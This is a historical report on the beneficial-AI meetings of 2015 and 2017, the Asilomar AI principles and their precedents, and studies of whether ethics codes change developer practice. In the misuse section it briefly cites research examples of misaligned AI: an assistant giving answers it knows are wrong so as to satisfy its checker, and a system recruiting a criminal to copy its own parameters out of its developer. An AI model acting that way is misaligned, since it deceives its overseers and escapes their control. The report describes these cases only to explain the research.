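# Beneficial AI conferences and community efforts to restrain malicious uses of AI: history and effects

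## What are beneficial-AI meetings, and what counts as malicious use of AI?

Beneficial-AI meetings are gatherings where people who build artificial intelligence (AI) discuss how to make it safe and good for society and what commitments they should make to one another. The two best known took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised both. Since then, people from those meetings, and many who attended neither, have tried to keep others from using AI to do harm. They have signed pledges, delayed the release of models, rewritten conference rules and built tools for spotting fakes, and companies have made public commitments. It is hard to say how much these efforts have achieved, partly because "effects" can mean anything from signatures on a pledge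 to a fall in the number of victims.

### Beneficial AI

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, uses "beneficial AI" to mean AI that its designers intend to be safe and good for society. By contrast, he wrote, the field at the time focused on making systems more capable and paid little attention to their social effects.

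The term "beneficial AI" covers more than preventing misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a background paper for the Asilomar meeting, describes the goal as AI that "remains robust and beneficial". Its topics include decision theory and ways of combining many people's preferences, which have little to do with criminal use of AI.

Some outsiders disliked the idea, including Robert Atkinson, president of a US technology-policy think tank, who attributed it to "Luddite-induced paranoia". The computer scientist Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015) that Atkinson had misread a shift toward altruism among AI researchers themselves. It mattered that researchers were asking for restraint, because a promise not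 to build something has little effect if the person making it could never have built it.

### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to harm others. For example, a man might clone a stranger's voice from a video, then call her father and ask for money in her name. *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* counts scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as malicious use. The article, from the civil-society project CADE, summarizes a report that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

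In an accident, nobody intends the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a patient who relies on medical advice from a chatbot that is wrong because of gaps in the chatbot's training data.

Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system itself acts against its developer's wishes. For example, an office assistant might give a confident answer that satisfies whoever checks it, even though the system knows the answer is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives a similar example. It uses "knowing" very broadly, to include even a bias the system picked up in training.

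The main reason to distinguish malicious use from mistakes is that they need different remedies. Shah and colleagues argue that testing and other ordinary safety engineering deal well with mistakes because there is no adversary. A fraudster is an adversary who rewords his request when a filter refuses it, or opens a second account, so a developer who wants to stop him has to limit who gets access and watch for suspicious use.

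These categories still overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own parameters out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Sources also use the terms differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* classifies the bad medical advice as "misuse" in a safety context, whereas this report classifies it as an accident. The taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues, reprinted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts plagiarism, which few people would call an attack, in the same domain as cyberattacks and humiliating sexual imagery.

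A more serious disagreement is over whose wishes count. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that the user intends "against the intent of the developer". Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, count all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and judge the harm from the victim's point of view. If a developer sells an app for undressing people in photographs, a customer who uses it that way does exactly what the developer intended, so only the 2018 definition covers the case. This wider definition suits this history better, since many of the pledges concern things that developers might build on purpose. Its drawbacks are that the term is loosely defined, as Brundage and colleagues admit, and that calling autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack people without a human deciding on each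 attack) "malicious" already means taking a side about who may fight whom.

### Dual use

Misuse is hard to prevent partly because harmful AI can look much like helpful AI. Research or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. The Stanford AI Lab also gives a narrower sense, civilian technology with military applications, but the broad one matters more here. Brundage and colleagues point out that a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Software that searches programs for security flaws helps both the engineers who fix them and the thieves who exploit them. Brundage and colleagues call AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is. They conclude that researchers may be unable simply to avoid producing work that others can use for harm, though some projects may call for special caution.

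Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that nobody would have refused to invent the telephone because evil people might misuse it. Instead, people would build it and look for a way to police the misuse, according to his remark in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). The comparison works best for AI that a company runs on its own computers, where it can see what customers ask for, much as a telephone company can trace a call. It works badly for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because its use doesn't pass through a central point where the developer could monitor it. The developer therefore has to put any restraints in place before release.

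### Why researchers thought they could restrain misuse themselves

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI lab DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" and not work with companies whose outcomes they disagreed with. He argued that researchers were scarce, so each had a good deal of power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with that remark and then tries to explain why it might be true.

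Part of the explanation is that AI specialists were scarce. Estimates of the talent pool at the time ran from about 22,400 people to 300,000, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Employers could not easily replace people who left. In a British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI said they had quit a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers. The survey was small and self-reported, but it suggests that the threat to quit was real.

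These people also knew one another. They went to the same few conferences and published on the same free websites. Belfield calls them an epistemic community, a term from political science for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and a common policy aim. He compares them to the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped shape the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences. Researchers also stayed in the network when they moved between universities and companies. One researcher interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) said that taking a job in industry no longer meant leaving the community. Researchers could therefore, in principle, bring habits of caution learned at a university into a corporate laboratory. The 2018 report on malicious use reflects this mix, with 26 authors who included people from Oxford, Cambridge,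 OpenAI and a digital-rights group. Belfield was one of them, so he writes as a participant.

He also saw that these conditions might not last. Universities were producing more graduates, online courses were teaching thousands of others, and a larger community whose members had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less cohesive. He thought demand could keep pace with supply, which would preserve AI workers' bargaining power but not necessarily their cohesion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, but treats the top researchers as few enough that governments might keep track of many of them. AI workers may also have become less willing to use their bargaining power. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and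 Algorithmic Collective Action*, finds that they are still skilled and mobile but that their resistance to employers seems to have lessened in recent years. Some of the evidence for this comes from outside the academic literature.

The scarcity of AI experts never gave researchers much control over who copied their work. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that others reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. The 2026 international report, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that many tools for making deepfakes (AI-made images, video or sound that pass for real) are free or cheap and "require no technical expertise". A few thousand experts can decide what the most advanced laboratories work on, but they have far less influence over someone running an older model on a laptop.

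### Extrinsic and intrinsic measures

In a 2017 paper, Baum named two ways to influence AI developers: extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures come from outside the AI community and can be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which make some designs more attractive than others. Both assume that developers do not already want to build beneficial AI, so somebody has to check that they comply and penalise them if they do not. Intrinsic measures try to make developers want to build it. Baum's examples include cultivating social norms, having people whom developers respect deliver the message, and stigmatising harmful designs.

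His main claim is that the two interact, because any rule from outside provokes a reaction among the people it binds, and that reaction can decide whether the rule works. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs generally succeed with little enforcement because most owners think the laws are reasonable. A constitutional ban on flag burning might instead lead to more burnt flags, since burning one would become a protest against censorship. Similarly, a ban on some kind of AI model would work well among developers who already thought the model was a bad idea, but developers who thought the ban was foolish would interpret it as narrowly as they could.

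This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Baum found little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI, so he borrowed his examples from other fields, and the flag example describes only what people believe would happen. The dog example may also make the theory look stronger than it is, because a careless owner will meet the neighbours again, while the developer of a model that helps a fraudster will probably never meet the victim. In a second paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum says a further obstacle is that many AI researchers, coming from computer science, regard the social effects of their work as someone else's job. Russell wanted to change this attitude by making benefit to society part of "how practitioners define what they do".

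Intrinsic measures are also limited because they act only on the people who build a tool. They don't reach a blackmailer who uses it, since he was not at the conference and does not care what its attendees think.

### Four levels of effect

Efforts to restrain malicious uses of AI can have different levels of effect, and it helps to name them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 researchers at a meeting sign a pledge never to build a tool that puts one person's face on another person's body in a video. The pledge has now had an effect at the level of signature. Its web page lists 400 names, but a fair number may belong to people in fields such as weather forecasting who would never have built such a tool anyway.

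A company that employs thirty of the signatories then adds a sentence to its product policy forbidding face-swapping features. The pledge has produced a written rule that will remain after the signatories leave, though people may not obey it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) complains more generally that research communities' ethics statements and codes of conduct typically lack any means of enforcement.

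The effort reaches working practice when people do their jobs differently because of it, for example when a product manager drops a planned feature or a reviewer sends a project back. The last level is the outcome, meaning less misuse, such as fewer people discovering themselves in pornographic videos they never made. An effort can succeed at the first three levels and still fail at this one. The company's would-be customers can download a free tool elsewhere, and a general image-editing model may do the same job even if nobody calls it a face-swapper.

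The levels need not come in this order. A laboratory may drop a project without any rule or pledge, because two engineers objected over lunch. That would change practice but leave almost no trace for outsiders to find.

Even when somebody counts outcomes, it is also hard to tell how much a pledge changed them. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose victims reported 1,000 fake videos a month before the pledge and 1,300 a month a year later. If reports would have risen to 1,600 without the pledge, it prevented 300 reports a month, even though the number rose.

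### The attribution problem

The same difficulty affects working practice. Suppose the company withdraws its existing face-swapping feature eight months after the pledge. In that time, parliament has made it a crime to distribute fake intimate images, a large customer has complained, a newspaper has found schoolboys using the feature on their classmates, and a competitor has withdrawn its own version. Any of these might have been enough to prompt the withdrawal, so the fact that it came after the pledge doesn't show that the pledge caused it.

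Google's part in Project Maven, an AI project of the US Department of Defense, became public in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. Belfield reasonably counts this as a success for activism, but his analysis also identifies other forces that could have moved the company, including its dependence on public goodwill and the cost of replacing skilled staff. We also can't tell from the dates whether earlier meetings on beneficial AI had made the employees more willing to sign.

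A practice is more likely to come from the developers' own convictions if it goes well beyond what the law or customers demand, or if it continues after press coverage fades. Internal documents from the time that explain the decision are better evidence, when they are available. Comparing signatories with non-signatories can mislead, because the people who sign a pledge against face-swapping were probably already the least likely to build a face-swapper.

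The rival causes also affect one another. If Baum is right that a law works better where developers already agree with it, a meeting that changed their minds deserves part of the credit for the law's success. Experts can also influence the law itself. Belfield describes how a 52-member group of academics, industry figures and civil-society representatives wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission, and how the responsible commissioner indicated that future EU regulation would build on that work. A company that changes its practice to comply with such a law is also responding indirectly to the AI community, though not necessarily to anyone who went to Puerto Rico.

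## Where did the meetings come from, and what did they agree?

The beneficial-AI meetings were modelled on an earlier meeting in biology, and the 2017 one took place at the same venue. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which laboratories make by joining genes from different organisms. They had already stopped some of their own experiments. Within a year and a half, a US government agency had turned their proposals into rules for the laboratories it funded.

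### The 1975 DNA meeting

The worry began with the work of Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who was joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus with tumour genes, to other DNA. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that the product might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure that his staff were safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But by the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where they still worked.

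In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking their colleagues to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were putting resistance genes into bacteria that lacked that type of resistance, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everybody observed the voluntary pause.

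The 1975 Asilomar meeting had to decide whether to lift the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. A few of the best-known participants objected to the outcome, but the meeting concluded that the work should continue under strict rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, it adopted two principles: scientists should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

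The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research in the United States, issued guidelines on this basis in July 1976. They gave each type of experiment two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1 (ordinary laboratory practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). The biological rating ran from EK1 to EK3 and determined which bacteria the scientist could use. EK2, for example, required bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines had force because NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold the money. Legislators proposed several laws during the 1970s, but none passed.

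AI had no equivalent of NIH. By 2015 companies were doing much of the leading work with their own money, so a careless researcher who lost a public grant might simply have moved to a better-paid job in industry. The field was also much larger. Recombinant DNA was a new technique in 1974, and one letter seems to have reached nearly everyone who could use it, whereas even low estimates of the AI talent pool ran to tens of thousands of people. The biologists could also name the experiments they wanted to stop, while many of the AI researchers who met in 2015 were worried about systems that nobody yet knew how to build.

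Berg himself doubted that the 1975 approach would work in other fields. He thought it had succeeded because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form, and he expected it to fail on questions involving a lot of economic self-interest. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critique of the AI meetings, quotes his later warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Biology had reached that point by 2000, when many of the original organisers met again and agreed that commercial interests, among other things, had made their approach unsuitable.

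The 1975 meeting is also a weak precedent for restraining misuse, because it dealt with accidents. Containment levels keep microbes inside a laboratory, but they don't stop a scientist who wants to release them. Critics later faulted the participants for ignoring biological warfare. Berg answered that such dangers were still far off and that the meeting had to deal with the hazards of imminent experiments. States addressed deliberate harm separately. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the treaty banning biological weapons came into effect a month after the Asilomar meeting.

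It is also unclear how much harm the guidelines prevented. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and most now think the danger was always small. The clearer achievement was that researchers followed common rules and kept the public's trust while they found this out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a history of the 1975 meeting six months after the first beneficial-AI conference. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) compares the meeting with the preparations then under way for AI safety. Grace interviewed Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore, among others, because the institute wanted to check "whether that basic story is true" (MIRI, *New Report*, 2015).

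### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI researchers had already held their own meeting at the Asilomar conference centre. It was a meeting of the presidential panel on long-term AI futures, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel.

The panel discussed misuse. *AI Out of Control* (2009), a blog post about a *New York Times* article on the meeting, mentions autonomous systems that escape human control, the use of AI in data mining, and synthetic speech that criminals could use to impersonate and defraud people. The blogger found the last two especially significant because the technology was already well developed and widespread. The post is a second-hand account, so it is a poor guide to how long the panel spent on each subject,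 but it shows that someone raised voice fraud years before voice cloning became cheap.

The blogger nicknamed the meeting "Asilomar II" and hoped its report would lead research funders to adopt new guidelines, but no equivalent of the NIH rules followed. The panel probably had more influence through the people involved. Horvitz signed the 2015 letter on AI safety, and he and Selman both sat on the committee that organised the 2017 conference.

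### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, mostly leading AI researchers from universities and companies, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. The purpose was to find promising research that would help society get the most from AI while avoiding the pitfalls.

The organisers kept journalists out to encourage people to speak frankly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), they also applied what they called Chatham House Rules, meaning that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. Most speakers posted their talks afterwards. At Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, reporters made up more than a tenth of the participants and wrote about the quarrels as well as the conclusions, which Berg thought had helped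 to win the public's trust. Meeting in private may have made it easier for company researchers to admit to worries, but outsiders had to take the conclusions on faith.

The participants produced an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. Over 70 people had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. They included Stuart Russell, the AAAI's president Tom Dietterich, Horvitz, all three founders of DeepMind, and several other Google staff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines for years, also signed. Thousands of others signed later.

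The letter was easy to sign because it asked for more research, which researchers rarely oppose, whereas the 1974 letter had asked biologists to give something up. It came with a more substantial document on research priorities, which Conn (2015) describes, in the institute's review of its year, as the key product of the conference.

At the end of the conference, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to the institute to fund grants for this research. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. On 1 July the institute announced that it would give about $7 million to 37 teams in a first round, using money from Musk and from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

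### What the grants paid for

In January 2017 the institute invited the grant recipients to a workshop to present their work. The programme, reproduced in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), grouped their talks by subject. It is only a rough guide to spending on each subject, since one project might have cost ten times as much as another.

Eighteen of the 26 talks were in technical sessions. Five were about value learning, which means getting a system to work out what people want instead of writing it all down by hand. Six covered verification, safe self-modification and complexity. Verification means proving mathematically that a program will stay within certain limits, and safe self-modification means making sure a program keeps its safety features when it rewrites itself. The other seven were about control and about getting systems to recognise and handle their own uncertainty. Outside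 the technical sessions, five talks covered governance and ethics, two covered education, and one led into a panel on prediction.

Almost all the technical work was about systems that fail to do what people want. A fraudster's system causes harm while doing exactly what he wants, and perfect value learning would make his voice-cloning assistant better at understanding his intentions. Some of the work could still help against misuse indirectly, for example if verification made software harder to hack.

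The session on governance and ethics came closest to the subject of misuse. Two of its speakers, Heather Roff and Peter Asaro, were known for their work on autonomous weapons, which count as misuse under this report's wide definition. No session had misuse in its title, and nothing on the programme was plainly about fraud, fake images or criminal hacking. The first round of grants changed working practice for 37 teams, but it therefore probably did little to restrain malicious use.

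### Asilomar, January 2017

The second conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, directly after the workshop. The institute invited the participants, and its list has about 155 names. (Blue and Hogan's figure of over 1,000 cannot be right.) Many of the people who ran or would later run the leading laboratories were there, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI; and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Other participants included Musk, Larry Page of Google, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the heads of some civil-society groups, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

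The sessions covered jobs and the economy, how and when people might build human-level AI, what superintelligence would mean, and law, policy and ethics. Participants agreed to a confidentiality rule that the organisers called a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Under this rule, the institute published videos and slides only if the speaker approved. It expected to post nearly everything, and the programme links to recordings of most talks and panels, but not of the breakout sessions, where small groups argued over the principles.

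Blue and Hogan object that the people who wrote these principles had a financial stake in AI, that the public had no say in the agenda, and that leading critics of the industry were missing. They are wrong about one of their examples, Meredith Whittaker, whose name is on the institute's list, and people from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch spoke on panels. But Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and Emily Bender, who had studied or would soon study the harm that existing systems were doing, are not on the list. Inviting them might have led to principles that dealt more with the people AI was harming in 2017.

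The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. Before the conference, the organisers read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, made a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and condensed it into a set of principles. They then surveyed the people they had invited and used the responses to revise the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and wrote new ones, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on each version. Every principle in the final list of 23 had the support of at least 90% of participants.

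This threshold is demanding, since sixteen objectors could block a principle if all 155 or so attendees voted. It also favours mild wording. In a hypothetical case where 80% of the room backed "nobody should build autonomous weapons" and 95% backed a sentence against an arms race in such weapons, only the weaker sentence could have been adopted.

The 90% figure also applies to each principle separately, which is weaker than 90% agreement on the whole list. If the participants were split into ten equal groups and each group rejected a different principle, those ten principles would each still have 90% support, yet every participant would disagree with something on the list. Real opinions were surely less scattered than that, but signing did not have to mean agreeing with all 23.

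### What the principles say about misuse

The principles fall into three groups: five on research issues, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), a legislative record, reproduces them in full. Four of them, all from the group on ethics and values, bear most directly on misuse:

- Responsibility (number 9) calls designers and builders of advanced AI "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions". They have a responsibility and an opportunity to shape those implications.
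- Shared Benefit (number 14) reads: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible."
- Non-subversion (number 17) is about the power that people gain by controlling highly advanced AI. This power "should respect and improve, rather than subvert, the social and civic processes" on which a healthy society depends.
- AI Arms Race (number 18) reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

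Other principles are relevant too. Under Race Avoidance (number 5), teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Under Common Good (number 23), people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, which rules out building it to help one state dominate the others.

The Responsibility principle is the only one that contains the word "misuse", and it doesn't specify what a developer should do about misuse. A company could read it as a duty to refuse dangerous customers, or it could decide that publishing a page of advice is enough. The principle on the arms race is more definite, but it opposes only a race, not the weapons themselves. The institute's letter of July 2015 had gone further by calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

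The Shared Benefit principle can conflict with the others. Giving a powerful model to as many people as possible also gives it to more fraudsters, and the principles do not specify which consideration should take priority. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the principles, thought that greater equality could instead reduce misuse. He told the institute that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or maliciously for personal gain, and that this danger would be smaller in a more equal society. That may be true over decades, but it would not have helped a developer in 2017 decide whether to release a particular tool.

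Other signatories' comments were more specific than the text they had signed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, warned that despots and terrorists would use autonomous weapons and that hackers would take them over. The principle included none of this, perhaps because a short sentence against an arms race was what nine in ten people could accept.

The principles also include no call for a pause in research. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* suggests defining an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call a moratorium on their research until they have met to sort out the issues. By that definition, the 2017 conference was not an Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute did not call for a pause on training the most powerful models until March 2023, when companies were already selling such models to the public.

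### Signatures and California's endorsement

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by 31 January 2017, according to CSER (2017). The total passed 3,800 by August 2018 and reached 5,720 by June 2023, the same figure given in the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters. Only 1,797 of these signatories were AI or robotics researchers. The rest were leaders and scholars from other fields, most of whom would never build an AI system, so the total overstates the commitment of the people whose work the principles were about.

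California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. Kevin Kiley, a member of the state Assembly, introduced the resolution, ACR 215, in April. It passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), and nobody in either house voted against it. The Future of Life Institute described this as a historic step, but acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

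Five years later another Assembly member, Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. It expressed the legislature's support but required nothing of developers. Its only instruction was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the author. Hoover nevertheless claimed in his supporting statement that it would ensure responsible and ethical use of AI and help protect the public from misuse. No organisation registered support or opposition. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 14 August 2023. Nine days later the Senate referred it to a committee, where it died.

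Neither the success nor the failure shows much, because a resolution that costs nothing and binds nobody can pass without opposition or lapse without anybody missing it. In terms of the four levels of effect, California added a very prominent signature. Researchers have since tested whether principles like these change what developers do.

### Beneficial AGI 2019

The Future of Life Institute returned to Puerto Rico for its third meeting, Beneficial AGI 2019, which opened on 2 January that year. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The new title shifted the emphasis further towards future systems and away from the tools criminals already had. The meeting produced nothing as prominent as the 2015 letter or the 2017 principles, so its influence is much harder to trace.

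### Did the meetings make AI safety respectable?

The institute's supporters claim that the meetings turned concern about AI safety from a fringe interest into a respectable one, which no count of signatures could prove. In the 2015 review, Conn says that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before Puerto Rico and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. Conn also cites a *Washington Post* article arguing that the movement for beneficial AI went mainstream in 2015. But Conn was writing for the organisation that had run the conference, and even if the account is accurate, other things happening at the time may have contributed to the change.

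Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine much cleverer than people could be disastrous if its goals were slightly wrong. Bill Gates and Musk praised it, and it was widely covered in the press. Deep learning, which trains large, many-layered neural networks on many examples, took off from 2012. Programs learned to play Atari games at a human level, and from 2010 to about 2015 the computing power used to train the leading systems doubled about every 5.7 months, after decades of doubling about every two years. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) argues that the attention that the book and deep learning attracted together "served as a rallying cry for research talent and funding".

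Deep learning is the strongest rival explanation, because it could affect people who had never heard of the Puerto Rico meeting. A researcher who thought in 2010 that human-level AI was centuries away could dismiss worries about it, but had more reason to reconsider after seeing what the new systems could do.

The funding is harder to separate from the meetings, since Musk announced his donation at one of them. But he was already an adviser to CSER and had praised Bostrom's book, so he might well have paid for safety research anyway. The fund drew nearly 300 applications. Only about 80 people had been in Puerto Rico, so most of the applicants presumably had not, and interest extended well beyond the guest list. But the number of applications doesn't show whether the letter had persuaded the applicants or whether they would have applied to any fund with $7 million to give away.

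The AAAI panel also counts against the idea that the subject was disreputable until 2015, since the field's main scientific society had put two well-established researchers in charge of studying long-term risks six years earlier. Still, the panel differed from a public letter signed by DeepMind's founders and the AAAI's president alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A young researcher who wanted to work on safety could show the list of signatories to a sceptical supervisor, and in the first half of 2015 she could also apply to the institute for a grant. A book or a faster computer chip would probably not have given her either of these things.

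Most likely, deep learning and Bostrom's book created most of the interest, and the meetings helped academics act on it sooner and more easily. This effect was limited even among attendees. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was at Asilomar and signed the principles, but he told the institute that worrying about superhuman AI was a distraction from bigger and nearer problems. He said he was far more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people than about a system deciding to do so by itself.

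## Did written principles change how developers work?

The Asilomar principles were one of many statements about how people should build and use AI that companies, governments, professional societies and campaign groups published from 2016 onwards. A review described in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) identified 84 of them. They mostly cover the same topics. In a comparison of 36 influential ones, all covered fairness, 97% covered privacy and 81% covered safety and security. Few researchers have tested whether reading these documents changed how developers work.

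### An experiment with a code of ethics

The most direct test used a code of ethics for computing in general, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted in 1972 and updated in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

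Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer and then decided what to do in 11 dilemmas. One was whether to copy data onto a personal hard drive to finish a job at home. Another was whether to write software that cheats on an official test, as engineers at Volkswagen had done with diesel emissions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, read a short version and could open the full text. The other learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

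The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among students or professionals. The result held when the researchers left out two students who apparently had not spent time on the code. "We were unable to find any effect," Emerson Murphy-Hill said in a 2018 press release from his university, NC State.

The experiment doesn't show that codes are useless. The comparison group also heard that the employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that general statement. It was also too small to detect modest effects. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the two actions, against 59% of the others. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, and only a gap of roughly 20 percentage points would have stood out. Participants read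 the code once and risked nothing by their answers, whereas a code at work might have its effect over years, through training and through colleagues who cite it. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, though others found no effect.

When the researchers asked students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of those 19 had agreed to write the cheating software. Of the other 44 students, 12 had. The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from real cases with visible consequences than from a code. But the study did not control which students knew about Volkswagen, so those who did may simply have been more interested in such matters. The professionals were more willing to cheat. Of the 49 who saw the code, 21 chose to write the software, as did 21 of the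 56 who did not see it.

McNamara and colleagues also cite an older study of whether codes of conduct stopped information systems employees from writing viruses, breaking into computers or committing bank fraud. The study found that the codes had little effect and that the employees' tendency to deny responsibility made more difference.

### What companies did after signing

Companies can change their routines in ways that an experiment on individuals can't capture. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, searched the web for what 24 companies had done after committing to AI principles. Nineteen had published their own principles. The other five qualified as members of the Partnership on AI, a coalition that large technology companies started in 2016 and whose members promise to try to uphold its tenets. He included only companies that built their own AI and left out Chinese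 companies and OpenAI, which had only recently begun to sell products.

De Laat concluded that about three of the largest companies had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing software tools for responsible AI and letting anyone use them. This is evidence that working practices changed at those three. The evidence about the other 21 is weaker, because a web search finds what companies publicise and would miss a product that a manager quietly cancelled. Releasing a tool also costs a company much less than turning away a customer, and the principles behind the tools had little to do with misuse. Their five common headings were fairness, transparency, security and safety, privacy, and accountability.

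Some commitments were easy to withdraw. Health Catalyst, a medical data company, was on the list only through the Partnership on AI, and by early 2021 it appeared to have left.

Many technology companies had not published AI principles. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, 77 of 200 large technology companies had public AI principles and 24 explained how they governed AI internally. None showed that it had comprehensively assessed the effects of its AI systems on human rights. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024.

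A company could do good work without publishing it, and interviews are one way to find out. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics, including employees, consultants and academics, and observed industry workshops and training programmes.

Their interviewees described several obstacles. Teams worked towards product launches, and companies rewarded measurable results, which put ethics at a disadvantage because it is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. With little support from senior managers, these staff had to persuade engineers and product managers one at a time, and companies often released products despite ethical concerns.

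These accounts come from people whose job was to push for more ethics, so they may notice their defeats more than an engineer would. But they also had the best view of what happened to a principle once it reached a product team. Their accounts fit a survey of software practitioners, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), in which 14 of 22 people who prioritized deadlines said this interfered with ethical considerations. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

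### What developers report and what they write down

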